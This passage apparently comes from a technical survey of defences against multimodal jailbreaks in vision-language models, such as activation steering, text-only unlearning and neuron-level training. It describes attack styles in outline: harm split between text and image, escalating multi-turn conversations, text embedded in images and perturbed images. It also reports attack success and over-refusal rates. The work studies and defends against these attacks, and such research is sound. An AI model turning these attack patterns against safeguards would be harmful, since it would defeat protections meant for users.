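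ShiftDC, which uses a caption to correct the shift an image causes in a model's activations, did little for inputs whose harm lies only in the combination of text and image. On SIUO, it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe rate only from 46.7% to 42.5%, and raised InternVL2-8B's from 61.7% to 68.9%. A caption that mentions burgers, next to a request for a slogan, still contains no explicit harm. Correcting the shift restores safety only if the model would have refused the same request with a caption in place of the image.

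### Describing the image before answering

Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, asked LLaVA-1.5-7B the same question, how to make the object in a picture, with 100 pictures of ordinary objects such as chairs and 100 of dangerous ones such as firearms. The model paid little attention to the objects. To measure how well its activations separated the two groups, they used the Fisher discriminant ratio:

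$$\text{FDR} = (\mu_s - \mu_u)^\top (\Sigma_s + \Sigma_u + \epsilon I)^{-1} (\mu_s - \mu_u)$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ are the average activations for safe and unsafe objects, the matrices $\Sigma$ describe the spread within each group, and $\epsilon I$ is a small term that keeps the calculation stable. If each activation were a single number, the ratio would be roughly the squared difference between the averages divided by the sum of the variances. For example, averages of 1 and 3 with both variances equal to 1 would give 4/2 = 2.

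The ratio was low for the original question, and adding an instruction to refuse unsafe requests did not raise it. Adding a one-sentence description of the image raised both the ratio and the attention to the object. With the description included, the safety instruction also helped. Removing the image but keeping the description lowered the ratio again.

Park and colleagues conclude that weak attention to dangerous parts of an image is a key cause of unsafe answers. The experiment shows that a description helps, but does not establish that extra attention is the reason. A description also puts the harm into words, especially when the prompt for it includes a request for any safety-critical context. Those words can trigger a model's text safeguards even if the model pays no more attention to the image.

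Their method, MoRAS, first has the model write the description, then adds it and the safety instruction to the user's question. The model generates the first three tokens of an answer to this rewritten question. MoRAS compares the probabilities behind those tokens with the ones typical of refusals, giving most weight to the first token. This yields a similarity $S$, which MoRAS converts into a risk score between 0 and 1:

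$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(S - S_b)}}$$

$S_b$ is the average similarity over 100 calibration examples, and $\alpha$ controls how sharply the risk rises around that average. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, $S_b$ is 0.712 and $\alpha$ is about 16. A similarity of 0.5 therefore gives a risk of 0.03, and a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.95.

The model then answers the original question, without the description or the safety instruction. For the first three tokens, MoRAS changes each final-layer activation $h$ to

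$$h' = h + r(\mu_p - h)$$

where $\mu_p$ is the average activation at that point in responses to 50 harmful typed requests. At a risk of 0.03, the activation moves 3% of the way to this average. At 0.95 it moves almost all the way, which nearly forces the answer to open with a refusal. The developer doesn't have to choose a separate steering strength for images, because the correction depends on the estimated risk of the whole input.

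The next table shows average attack success over five sets of attacks, as judged by a safety classifier, and scores on MM-Vet.

| Model | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | MM-Vet, before | MM-Vet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.3% | 6.7% | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 23.4% | 1.3% | 52.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 25.6% | 1.4% | 48.7 | 46.9 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5 | 21.5% | 4.3% | 50.1 | 49.8 |

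For LLaVA-1.5-7B, answering the rewritten question directly was almost as safe as using the full method. On one set of attacks, the success rate fell from 47.2% to 7.1% with rewriting alone and to 7.6% with all three steps. But rewriting alone lowered the MM-Vet score to 28.6. Most of the protection therefore comes from rewriting the question, while the scaled steering mainly limits the side effects of rewriting on harmless requests. On XSTest, refusals of harmless requests rose only from 4.0% to 7.2%, compared with 62.4% under Wu and colleagues' fixed-strength steering.

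All four models are old. The attacks are also not a strict test of split intent, because several put harmful words or objects in the image, where a good image filter could catch them without the text. Park and colleagues did not test MoRAS on SIUO, where an accurate description of an image might mention only burgers.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Harm can also be spread over several messages, so checking each message separately can miss it, just as checking each modality separately can. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 12,032 conversations about everyday images, each with three user messages. In escalating conversations, the first two messages are innocent and the third reveals the harmful aim. In context-switch conversations, the user states a harmful aim first and then asks questions that would be innocent without it. Every harmful conversation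 is paired with a harmless version that differs in only one message. In the harmless version of a conversation about a photo of people near a cliff edge, the user ends by asking about safety equipment.

The benchmark separately measures how well a model recognizes the user's intent and how well it responds. In a multiple-choice question, the model picks the intent from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-5-mini rates the model's responses from 1 to 5, for safety in harmful conversations and helpfulness in harmless ones. The table shows five of the 15 models, none of them current. The results pool conversations that include images with text-only versions that describe the scene.

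| Model | Conversation | Harmful intent recognised | Safety (1–5) | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Escalating | 74.8% | 3.40 | 3.82 |
| GPT-5.2 | Context switch | 94.3% | 4.50 | 4.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Escalating | 82.7% | 4.32 | 3.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Context switch | 96.0% | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | Escalating | 62.7% | 2.45 | 3.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | Context switch | 87.8% | 2.85 | 3.65 |
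| Qwen3-VL-8B | Escalating | 49.0% | 2.42 | 3.59 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Context switch | 76.2% | 2.87 | 3.65 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Escalating | 50.1% | 2.49 | 3.23 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Context switch | 80.0% | 2.27 | 3.19 |

All five models recognised harmful intent less often when it emerged gradually. But recognising it did not guarantee a safe response. In context-switch conversations, GPT-4.1 recognised harmful intent 87.8% of the time but scored only 2.85 for safety. Llama 3.2 90B recognised it far more often in these conversations than in escalating ones, yet its safety score was lower.

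Liu, Kim and colleagues compared how three models responded to the image and text-only versions, and found that Llama 3.2 90B and Claude Opus 4.5 responded more safely with the image. In context-switch conversations, the image also made Claude less helpful. *CSR-Bench*, by contrast, found that models generally did worse with images, so applying the same extra correction to every conversation with an image would suit only some models.

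Five existing defences gave mixed results on Qwen3-VL-8B. The most effective, a defensive instruction called DPP, raised the model's safety score from 2.42 to 3.74 in escalating conversations and from 2.87 to 4.05 in context-switch ones, with little change in helpfulness. The instruction made the model more cautious but did not improve its understanding of the user's aim. In context-switch conversations, the model's recognition of harmful intent fell from 76% to 54%.

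### Failing to perceive and failing to refuse

GPT-4.1's results are the clearest evidence of a model recognising harm but failing to act on it. But the multiple-choice question lists the harmful intent as an option, so the model may select it there without having identified it when answering the user.

Xiao and colleagues' manual analysis covers perception more directly. They read 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, half from VLSBench and half from SIUO. In 37% of the answers, the model apparently failed to detect the dangerous element in the input. The other 63% mentioned that element but raised no safety concern. It is unclear how SIUO supplied 100 unsafe answers, because the model's unsafe rate in the main test corresponds to only about 78. The 37% may also be too high, since a model can detect something without mentioning it. Having the model describe each image first, as Pan and colleagues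 did, would have helped to show which of the unmentioned elements it had detected.

On this evidence, most failures occur after the model has taken in the relevant content. That favours judging an input's meaning as a whole once the modalities have been combined, either inside the backbone or with a filter that receives the whole conversation. A check in the earliest layers may come too early, since Harwath and colleagues found that those layers of Gemma 4 12B process each modality largely separately.

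Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, argue that some models do judge safety too soon. They studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that draw information from other tokens, and found that those most important for refusing harmful inputs were mainly in early layers. Disabling five heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B made 59% of previously refused attacks succeed. In another old model, MiniGPT-v2, harmful and harmless inputs formed clearly separate groups only around the middle layers. But the early heads may simply collect information that later layers need to judge safety. Xiao and colleagues found that steering affected refusal most from layer 19 onwards in Qwen3-VL-8B.

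If the image encoder loses a small but dangerous detail, the backbone cannot combine that detail with the text, so judging the combined meaning later cannot catch harm that depends on it. MoRAS has the same limit, because the model that missed the detail also writes the description of the image.

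## Can safety learned from text protect the other modalities?

Safety learned from text can protect models against many harmful images and videos, but developers still need some inputs from those modalities to calibrate and test it. The clearest example is MARS, a steering method by D'Incà and colleagues that takes its refusal direction from typed requests and corrects it with a few randomly coloured images. Without learning from any harmful videos, MARS raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on a test of video jailbreaks from 28.8% to 88.2%. However, it cut another model's score on a general exam by a quarter.

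### The case for text

Harmful text is easier to collect than harmful images or videos, and less disturbing for the people who label it. Each new modality also multiplies the ways a user can combine inputs, so a collection of multimodal attacks covers a smaller share of what a model may receive. *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) used this argument to propose safety training on text alone. Text-only training was also faster, taking 2.2 hours for LLaVA-1.5, compared with about 14 hours for training on pairs of images and text on the same type of GPU.

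Every input passes through the backbone, so a change there could affect all modalities. An experiment unrelated to safety makes this plausible. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* took a vector for "red" from a text-only Gemma 2 model and added it to the image activations of PaliGemma 2, which uses Gemma 2 as its backbone. The model then called a yellow-orange image orange at moderate steering strength and red at high strength. A text vector for counting raised another model's accuracy on a visual counting test from 59.8% to 94.0%. But text supplied only the direction of the vectors, and the researchers chose the layer and strength using hundreds of questions about images.

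### Why text steering rejected harmless images

D'Incà and colleagues first tried a simple form of steering on three models. They computed a refusal direction $\hat d$ at each layer from 100 harmful and 100 harmless typed instructions. They then asked the models to caption safe and unsafe images while changing each activation $h$ to

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 doubles the activation's score along the refusal direction, $h \cdot \hat d$. Harmful inputs should have positive scores and move towards refusal, while harmless inputs should have negative scores and move away from it.

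At most layers, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the text direction carried useful information about images. But steering at layer 10 made Gemma 3 4B reject 96.4% of safe images, which is the over-refusal mentioned in the first section.

The cause was a representation shift. In Gemma 3, safe and unsafe images had high positive scores, so the formula pushed both towards refusal. Without steering, the model refused almost none of the safe images, so the high scores did not mean that it had classified them as harmful. Attaching an image raised the score here but lowered it in the toy example from the first section. The direction of the shift evidently varies between models, as it did in the blank-image study.

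To estimate the shift, D'Incà and colleagues gave each model randomly coloured images, which have no harmful content and no recognisable subject. They averaged the resulting activations to get $\mu$ and subtracted it from the activation of every image. The new score is

$$(h - \mu)\cdot\hat d = h \cdot \hat d - \mu \cdot \hat d$$

Since $\mu \cdot \hat d$ is the same for every image, the correction shifts all scores equally, so it cannot separate harmful photos from harmless ones if their scores overlap.

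The paper reports that centring also improves a measure of how well the direction separates safe from unsafe images. That measure uses cosine similarity, which divides each score by the length of the activation. Subtracting a large shared component shortens the activations, so the measure can rise even though the gap between the undivided scores stays the same.

### A gate and a limited step

After centring, MARS uses a one-sided gate, which moves the activation towards refusal if the new score is positive and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

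To decide how far, it measures the distance from the centred activation to two reference points, the average for typed requests that the model answered and the average for those it refused. The smaller distance, $r$, is the length of the step. The paper writes the step as a multiple of the score, but then divides by the score's size, so the score cancels out. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the rule is

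$$h' = \begin{cases} h + r\,\hat d & \text{if } (h-\mu)\cdot\hat d > 0 \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The step limit is meant to keep the activation within a region the model learned from text. But the score cancels out, so it determines only whether MARS steers and does not directly affect how far.

For example, let $\hat d$ be (0.6, 0.8), as before, and suppose the coloured images have an average activation of (10, 5), which scores 10, and the model refuses image inputs that score above 12. After centring, the text averages are (−1.5, −2) for answered requests and (1.5, 2) for refused ones.

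A harmful photo has the activation (11.5, 5.5), which becomes (1.5, 0.5) after centring and scores 1.3, so the gate opens. The nearer text average, (1.5, 2), is 1.5 away, so MARS adds 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2) to the original activation. The result, (12.4, 6.7), scores 12.8, and the model refuses. The table compares this with doubling the original score.

| Photo | Activation | Original score | Centred score | Score after doubling | Score after MARS |
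|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (11.5, 5.5) | 11.3 | 1.3 | 22.6, refuses | 12.8, refuses |
| Harmless | (8.5, 4.5) | 8.7 | −1.3 | 17.4, refuses | 8.7, answers |
| Harmless, near the zero point | (10.06, 5.08) | 10.1 | 0.1 | 20.2, refuses | 12.5, refuses |

The last row shows a weakness of the rule. The photo in that row is barely on the refusal side, but MARS moves it further than the harmful photo because even the nearer text average is 2.4 away. This may explain some of the over-refusal that remains in real models.

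MARS also uses text to choose the layer. It favours layers where the refusal direction stays similar when computed from a second set of typed requests, where harmful and harmless requests are easy to separate, and where harmless requests are far from the midpoint. The chosen layers were between 22 and 26 in all five models. MARS steers only the first token of the model's answer.

### Results on five models

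The table shows results before and after MARS. The image task was to write a caption, and each harmful video clip came with a harmless-sounding question. D'Incà and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases. MMMU is a set of college-level exam questions that include images.

| Model | Safe images refused | Unsafe images refused | Harmful videos refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
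| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% → 1.3% | 18.2% → 43.3% | – | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% → 7.3% | 0.2% → 68.1% | 28.8% → 69.2% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5% → 10.3% | 11.2% → 70.4% | 4.7% → 11.9% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% → 2.2% | 14.2% → 78.5% | 28.8% → 88.2% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% → 0.6% | 22.9% → 51.1% | 26.2% → 78.2% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

Refusals of unsafe images rose by 25 to 68 percentage points. Centring was essential for Molmo2 and InternVL3.5, which refused 99.2% and 63.9% of safe images without it. Centring reduced Qwen3-VL's refusals of safe images from 14.8% to 2.2%, but also reduced its refusals of unsafe ones from 97.9% to 78.5%, as one would expect from moving a threshold. Removing the gate hardly changed refusals and lowered scores on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, by at most about two points.

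The correction also needs little data. The main experiments used 128 coloured images, but eight worked almost as well. MARS also helped LLaVA-1.5 13B, which had refused only 33 of the 100 harmful typed instructions. Refusals of unsafe images rose by 28.1 points, although the refusal direction came from just those 33 examples.

The gain of 59.4 points for Qwen3-VL on videos is the strongest evidence that a text direction can work beyond still images. But D'Incà and colleagues did not test harmless videos, so the over-refusal rate is unknown. InternVL3.5 still answered most of the harmful clips. It is capable of refusing them, because it refused 76.9% with SASA, a defence that Wang, Ma and colleagues trained on multimodal data. The average from still images may be a poor correction for InternVL3.5's video activations, but D'Incà and colleagues did not test this.

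Multimodal training data did not always give better results. SASA made Qwen3-VL refuse only 40.3% of the harmful videos, less than half as many as MARS did. SASA made Gemma 3 refuse 90.0% of unsafe images, but also 71.1% of safe ones.

The utility results have one serious exception. Qwen3.5 lost 12.6 points on MMMU and 11.1 on MMMU-Pro, where its accuracy fell from 35.6% to 24.5%. The paper calls this "modest over-refusal", but the model lost a quarter of its original score on MMMU and almost a third on MMMU-Pro. The same model refused just 0.6% of safe images when writing captions, so a developer who checked for over-refusal only with ordinary photos would have missed the problem.

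Checking for stock refusal phrases is also an imperfect way to measure safety. On HADES, a set of harmful images with embedded text, 88.3% of answers from InternVL3.5 with MARS contained such a phrase, but Llama Guard, a safety classifier, rated only 79.8% of all answers safe. At least 8.5% of the answers therefore contained a refusal phrase but were rated unsafe.

### Does text training carry over?

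MARS strengthens a refusal mechanism that the model already has. In an earlier paper, *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary multimodal training did not by itself extend that mechanism to images. They had a model caption 20,531 images of weapons, blood, pornography, insulting gestures, alcohol and cigarettes. They then asked three models to describe the harmful content, given either the image or its caption.

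For guns, LLaVA-1.6 avoided a toxic response 51.9% of the time when given the caption and 2.0% when given the image. Qwen-VL-Chat's rates for knives were 88.7% and 5.4%. With captions, the models were about as safe as the original language models they were built on, so multimodal training had preserved text safety without extending it to images.

Some of these rates are hard to interpret as failure rates, because describing a photo of someone drinking is not necessarily harmful. But the gap between captions and images appeared in all seven categories and all three models.

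Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the layers where words of apology first gain the most probability, and found that the activations for an image differed there from those for its caption. Their method, text-guided alignment, retrieves text related to each training image and uses it to bring the image's activations closer to those of text with the same meaning. They report that this extended text safety to images without safety training on images and preserved general performance. MARS instead corrects the activations while the model runs, without changing its training.

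Chakraborty and colleagues had already tried adding new safety training to the backbone, using only text. Their method, unlearning, trains a model to stop producing certain outputs. They minimised

$$L = -0.5\,L_{\text{harmful}} + L_{\text{refusal}} + L_{\text{normal}}$$

The first term measures how unlikely the model is to give a harmful answer to a harmful request, and the second measures how unlikely it is to refuse. The first term has a minus sign, so training makes the harmful answer less likely, while the second term makes the refusal more likely. The third term penalises changes in how the model responds to harmless questions. The encoder and projector stayed frozen.

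The next table compares two ways of protecting LLaVA-1.5, this method and training on images. It shows attack success, as judged by Llama Guard, on two sets of attacks that use both text and images. FigStep consists of harmful requests written in images, and JailBreakV contains a much wider range of attacks.

| Training | Training data | Time (hours) | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailBreakV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
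| None | – | – | 75.7% | 37.5% |
| Unlearning | Text only | 2.2 | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning | FigStep | 14.7 | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | FigStep | 13.7 | 61.1% | 38.2% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | JailBreakV | 14.3 | 7.9% | 6.8% |

Text-only unlearning was the most effective method and needed by far the least compute. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that multimodal data add nothing, but the table does not isolate the effect of modality. FigStep is small and narrow. Fine-tuning on the broader JailBreakV data was almost as effective as text-only unlearning on Jailbreak in Pieces, but the researchers did not try unlearning with JailBreakV. The results better support a point they acknowledge, that a dataset's coverage of different harms matters more than its modality.

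These findings do not necessarily contradict those of Xu and colleagues, who tested safety that the model inherited from its backbone. Unlearning also penalises harmful output directly, so it may work even when the model does not represent the image as harmful.

### How far does text unlearning reach?

*One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) repeated text-only unlearning on three old models that connect images to the backbone in different ways. FigStep attacks then succeeded less than 5% of the time on all three. But when the researchers wrote harmful requests into new images in 11 styles, Llama Guard classified as unsafe 16.3% of LLaVA-1.5's answers, 19.2% of InstructBLIP's and 39.4% of IDEFICS's. A model's resistance to FigStep was therefore a poor guide to its resistance to other styles of written image.

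The paper also states that attackers recovered 58% to 69% of the unlearned behaviour, but that range counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase, including incoherent ones. The Llama Guard figures are probably too low. In a sample of answers given after unlearning, human reviewers found that Llama Guard had missed 74% of the unsafe ones. The true rates probably lie between the two measures.

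Unlearning from images transferred less well to text. On 72 typed requests, Llama Guard judged 13.9% of LLaVA-1.5's answers unsafe, compared with 9.7% for IDEFICS and 2.8% for InstructBLIP. This favours starting with text. So does the finding that changing only the backbone improved safety on typed requests, while changing only the image encoder or its connection to the backbone did not. That finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because in LLaVA-1.5, for example, a typed request never passes through the encoder or the connection, so changing either part could not have affected the answer.

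Balaji and colleagues developed CrossInf to improve transfer by training only the parts of the backbone that most strongly link the two modalities. The harmful training data can come from one modality, but choosing which parts to train requires about 50 examples from the other. In the three models trained with CrossInf, Llama Guard found no unsafe answers to the new written images.

The other measure, the rate of non-refusal, is less encouraging. The paper's headline results use a different share of the backbone for each model, chosen to minimize this rate on these same images. With the settings the researchers say they used for all their tests, LLaVA-1.5 still failed to refuse 62.5% of the time, compared with 69.2% after ordinary unlearning. For InstructBLIP, the rate rose from 57.7% to 63.5%. Only IDEFICS improved greatly, from 64.4% to 22.1%. Many of these answers may be harmless nonsense,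 but the classifier misses most unsafe answers, so its results cannot confirm this.

### Training a few shared neurons

A developer can also restrict training to individual neurons. In *Precise Shield*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that contribute strongly when a model refuses harmful inputs but not when it handles harmless ones. They then trained only the weights feeding those neurons, which make up less than 0.03% of the model.

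They tested three models in ten languages on harmful text-image pairs. In some pairs the harm was mainly in the text, and in others mainly in the image. For their Qwen model, training cut the attack success rate from 19.6% to 5.5% for harmful text and from 30.7% to 6.2% for harmful images. The trained model still answered 98% of the harmless requests in XSTest, and its scores on general tests stayed about the same.

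The choice of neurons contributed little to these gains. Training the same number of randomly chosen neurons cut attack success to 7.3% for text and 7.7% for images, so most of the protection came from the training data, which included harmful images. The selected neurons still matter to the original model. Disabling them raised attack success to 58.4% for harmful text and 51.2% for harmful images, while disabling random neurons had little effect.

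The 70% to 80% overlap between safety neurons for text and images applies within each language. Between languages the overlap was lower, at about 55% to 60% for French, Spanish and German, and 30% to 40% between Chinese and the European languages. The figure for text and images may be an overestimate, because the harmful inputs used to find the neurons came with an explicit instruction to refuse, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

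A transfer test gives a better idea of how much protection the modalities share. Using the neurons found for harmful text reduced attack success on harmful images by an average of 45%. If that reduction applies to Qwen's average attack success rate of 30.7%, about 17% of attacks would still succeed, nearly three times the rate after training with both kinds of neuron. Transfer from images to text was stronger, reducing attack success by 60%. Balaji and colleagues found the opposite pattern, so it is unclear which direction generally works better. The test is also an imperfect measure of text-only protection, because even the text neurons came from inputs that included an image.

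*One Anchor for All* (2026) also trains a small set of shared neurons on English safety data and reports that the protection extends to other languages and modalities. Finding those neurons still requires harmful examples in several languages, including examples where most of the risk comes from the image.

### What each modality still has to provide

An estimate of its representation shift is the most useful thing another modality can provide. For images, this takes almost no effort, because a few coloured squares or patterns contain no harmful material and need no labels. Audio has no proven equivalent. Silence or noise might work, but speech contains rhythm and a voice even when its words are harmless, so neutral spoken sentences may be a better choice. Lin and colleagues did not test this kind of correction in their failed attempts to steer audio models.

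A developer also needs to test the model on harmless examples from every intended use. Qwen3.5's exam results show that captions of ordinary photos are not enough, and videos need their own tests. If a text defence makes the model refuse harmless inputs in one modality, these examples reveal the problem without exposing anyone to harmful material.

Developers still need harmful examples for testing, even if they never train on them. Tests of InternVL3.5 on video and tests with new styles of written image both exposed failures that results on other inputs had not predicted. Chen and colleagues' theoretical bound cannot replace these tests, because it applies only if the defended model represents both modalities similarly.

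Calibration does not help with visual harms that the backbone never learned to refuse, or with harm that arises only when text and image are combined.

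## How should a defence weight its corrections?

A defence can correct a model's activations separately for text and images, but no study has established how much weight each correction should get. One published formula gives more weight to whichever correction is larger. Its developers' proof that it is optimal fails, and they did not compare it with equal weights. Other experiments suggest that the right weights depend on the model, the attacks it faces and how many harmless requests a developer is willing to let the model refuse.

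The formula is part of CARE, a defence that Fu, Lou and colleagues tested on two open models, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

### Two harmful subspaces

To decide where to intervene, Fu and colleagues blocked groups of layers and measured how often attacks succeeded. The success rate rose most when they blocked layers 12 to 14 of Qwen2.5-VL or layers 16 to 18 of LLaVA-OneVision, so those layers presumably help the models refuse. Within these layers, the feed-forward network, which processes each token position on its own, mattered more than attention. CARE therefore corrects the output of feed-forward networks in the middle layers. The choice of layers seems to make little difference in Qwen2.5-VL, where attack success averaged 11.5% when CARE corrected the middle layers, 12.1% for the early ones and 13.8% for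 the late ones.

CARE then needs examples of harmful and harmless activations. It takes them separately from image tokens and text tokens, and keeps the eighth of the tokens that a similarity measure ranks as most relevant. For each modality, it looks for directions $u$ with a high value of

$$\lambda = \frac{u^\top C_m\, u}{u^\top C_b\, u}$$

The matrices $C_m$ and $C_b$ describe how widely the harmful and harmless activations spread around their own averages. If the harmful activations have a variance of 9 along some direction and the harmless ones have a variance of 1, the ratio is 9. A direction with a variance of 4 in both groups has a ratio of 1, so it is a poor candidate for the harmful subspace, which consists of the 256 directions with the highest ratios.

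CARE tries to remove the directions along which harmful inputs vary unusually widely, and does not directly push the model towards refusal. Its subspace is quite different from a refusal direction, because CARE centres each group on its own average, which discards the difference between the averages.

While the model runs, CARE makes two corrected copies of each activation $h$, one for each modality:

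$$h_{\text{img}} = P_{\text{img}}\,h + \gamma\,(I - P_{\text{img}})\,b, \qquad h_{\text{txt}} = P_{\text{txt}}\,h + \gamma\,(I - P_{\text{txt}})\,b$$

Each $P$ equals $I - UU^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are the harmful directions for that modality. The first term is meant to remove the harmful component of the activation. The second replaces it with the corresponding component of a harmless activation $b$, in an amount set by $\gamma$.

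As printed, the formula does not remove the harmful component exactly. To do so, it would need perpendicular vectors of length 1, but CARE scales each vector so that the harmless activations have a variance of 1 along it. If their standard deviation along a direction is 0.5, the vector has length 2 and the formula subtracts four times as much as it should. The software may rescale the vectors first, but Fu and colleagues do not describe doing so.

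CARE finally combines the two copies:

$$h' = w\,h_{\text{img}} + (1-w)\,h_{\text{txt}}, \qquad w = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the image correction, measured as the distance between $h_{\text{img}}$ and $h$, and $\beta$ is the size of the text correction. If the image correction has size 3 and the text correction has size 1, the image correction gets a weight of 0.75. The paper's main formula has a slightly different numerator, apparently because of a typo, but its proof uses the numerator given here.

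### Results with and without each correction

The table shows attack success for Qwen2.5-VL, as judged by the HarmBench classifier. JailBreakV mostly pairs typed jailbreaks with pictures, while MM-SafetyBench puts much of the harmful content in the images. The last two columns use images with perturbations optimised to elicit either toxic language or answers to harmful requests.

| Correction | JailBreakV | MM-SafetyBench | Perturbed images, toxic language | Perturbed images, harmful requests |
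|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 36.3% | 61.1% | 73.2% |
| Random | 22.3% | 36.1% | 64.4% | 73.1% |
| Image only | 14.3% | 17.5% | 15.5% | 27.5% |
| Text only | 10.7% | 26.7% | 46.1% | 30.2% |
| Both (CARE) | 6.6% | 8.7% | 4.6% | 10.7% |

Using both corrections together worked best on every test. The text correction was more useful against typed jailbreaks, and the image correction against harmful or perturbed images. In the last column, however, the two were almost equally effective, even though the attack was in the image. Evidently, a correction derived from text tokens can remove traces left by an attack that enters through an image.

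These results do not test the weighting formula. Fu and colleagues do not explain what happened to the weights when they removed one correction. If the remaining correction got all the weight, the experiment tested $w = 0$ and $w = 1$, and showed that a mixture is better than either extreme. If it kept its usual weight, the single corrections were also weaker than they could have been. In either case, the experiment did not compare the formula with a fixed mixture, such as equal weights for every input, so the formula could be much better than a fixed mixture or no better at all.

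The size of CARE's advantage over other defences is also uncertain. Without a defence, JailBreakV attacks on LLaVA-OneVision succeed 45.7% of the time in one table and 22.0% in another. CARE's result for the same model on perturbed images with harmful requests is 8.5% in the first table and 15.1% in the second. CARE had the lowest attack success on JailBreakV and MM-SafetyBench, but ASTRA, an earlier steering method, did better in three of the four toxic-language tests on Qwen2.5-VL.

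ShiftDC, which corrects only the shift that an image causes, had an attack success rate of 10.3% on MM-SafetyBench, close to CARE's 8.7%. The difference was much larger for perturbed images designed to elicit toxic language, at 15.7% for ShiftDC and 4.6% for CARE. Using two subspaces may therefore help most against attacks that a caption cannot describe.

### Why the weighting theorem fails

The supplement to *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* presents the formula as a theorem, "Optimal Modality Weighting". It claims that the weight $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ minimises

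$$w\,\alpha^2 + (1-w)\,\beta^2$$

This expression is linear in $w$, so unless the two corrections are the same size, its minimum over the range from 0 to 1 is at the end that puts all the weight on the smaller correction. The table shows the values when $\alpha$ is 3 and $\beta$ is 1.

| Choice | Weight on image correction | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| CARE's formula | 0.75 | 7 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 5 |
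| True minimum | 0 | 1 |

When the corrections differ in size, CARE's formula always does worse than equal weights on its own objective, because it favours the larger correction. CARE acknowledges in its proof that the objective is linear, then introduces "proportional allocation based on intervention strength", which is the formula the proof is meant to justify. The theorem also includes this proportionality as a constraint, which allows only one value of $w$ and so leaves nothing to minimise.

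The objective would be a strange one to minimise anyway, because it penalises large corrections. If the weights didn't have to add up to 1, the best choice would be to leave every activation unchanged, however harmful the input.

The proof also compares the formula to inverse-variance weighting, a standard way to combine noisy measurements by giving less weight to those with more variance. If 3 and 1 were the standard deviations of two measurements, their variances would be 9 and 1, and the first measurement would get a weight of 0.1. CARE's formula would give it 0.75.

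A different argument can justify the formula in a special case. Suppose an activation has a harmful component of size 3 that only the image correction removes, and another of size 1, at right angles to it, that only the text correction removes. If we ignore the harmless term that CARE adds back, mixing the corrected copies leaves $3(1-w)$ of the first component and $w$ of the second. The formula gives $w = 0.75$, which makes both remainders 0.75. Any other weight would make one of them larger, so the formula minimises the larger remainder, which might suit a developer most concerned about the worst case.

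Even in this special case, the best weight depends on the goal. A weight of 0.9 would minimise the sum of the squared remainders. Removing the components one after the other would eliminate both completely, but it would change the activation more. The formula may work well as a heuristic, but neither the theorem nor the experiments show that it is the best choice.

A large correction also doesn't necessarily indicate serious harm. D'Incà and colleagues found that, before they centred activations with coloured images, even safe images could have a large component along a text refusal direction. If CARE's harmful subspace for images also captures features that ordinary pictures share, the image correction could get a high weight just because the input includes a picture.

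### Correcting the image when the harm is in the text

In CARE, the weights apply to two corrections of the same activation. A defence can instead weight individual parts of the image, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, proposed. Their method, DTR, computes a refusal direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless typed requests. For each new input, it then gives every image token a weight between 0 and 1. With the refusal direction scaled to length 1 and written as $\hat r$, DTR chooses the list of weights $a$ that minimises

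$$-\,\hat r \cdot x(a) + 0.1\,\lVert x(a) - x \rVert$$

Here $x$ is the original activation at the last position of the prompt, and $x(a)$ is the activation after reweighting. The first term rewards movement towards refusal, and the second penalises any change to the activation. DTR takes only four optimisation steps, then discards the image tokens with the lowest weights.

In the toy model from the first section, a harmful typed request scores 6.4 alone and 3.4 with an image, and the refusal boundary is 4. Suppose one patch of the image lowers the score by 2 and another lowers it by 1. Reducing the first patch's weight to 0.25 shrinks its effect to 0.5, so the score becomes 4.9 and the model refuses.

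DTR relies on the idea that reweighting moves jailbreaks much further towards refusal than it moves harmless inputs. Jiang and colleagues found this difference between 100 harmful inputs from HADES and 100 harmless questions from MM-Vet. The strongest HADES attack combines a generated picture, written text and a perturbation. On a LLaVA model built on Llama 2, DTR cut that attack's success rate from 56.9% to 15.9%, as judged by GPT-4o.

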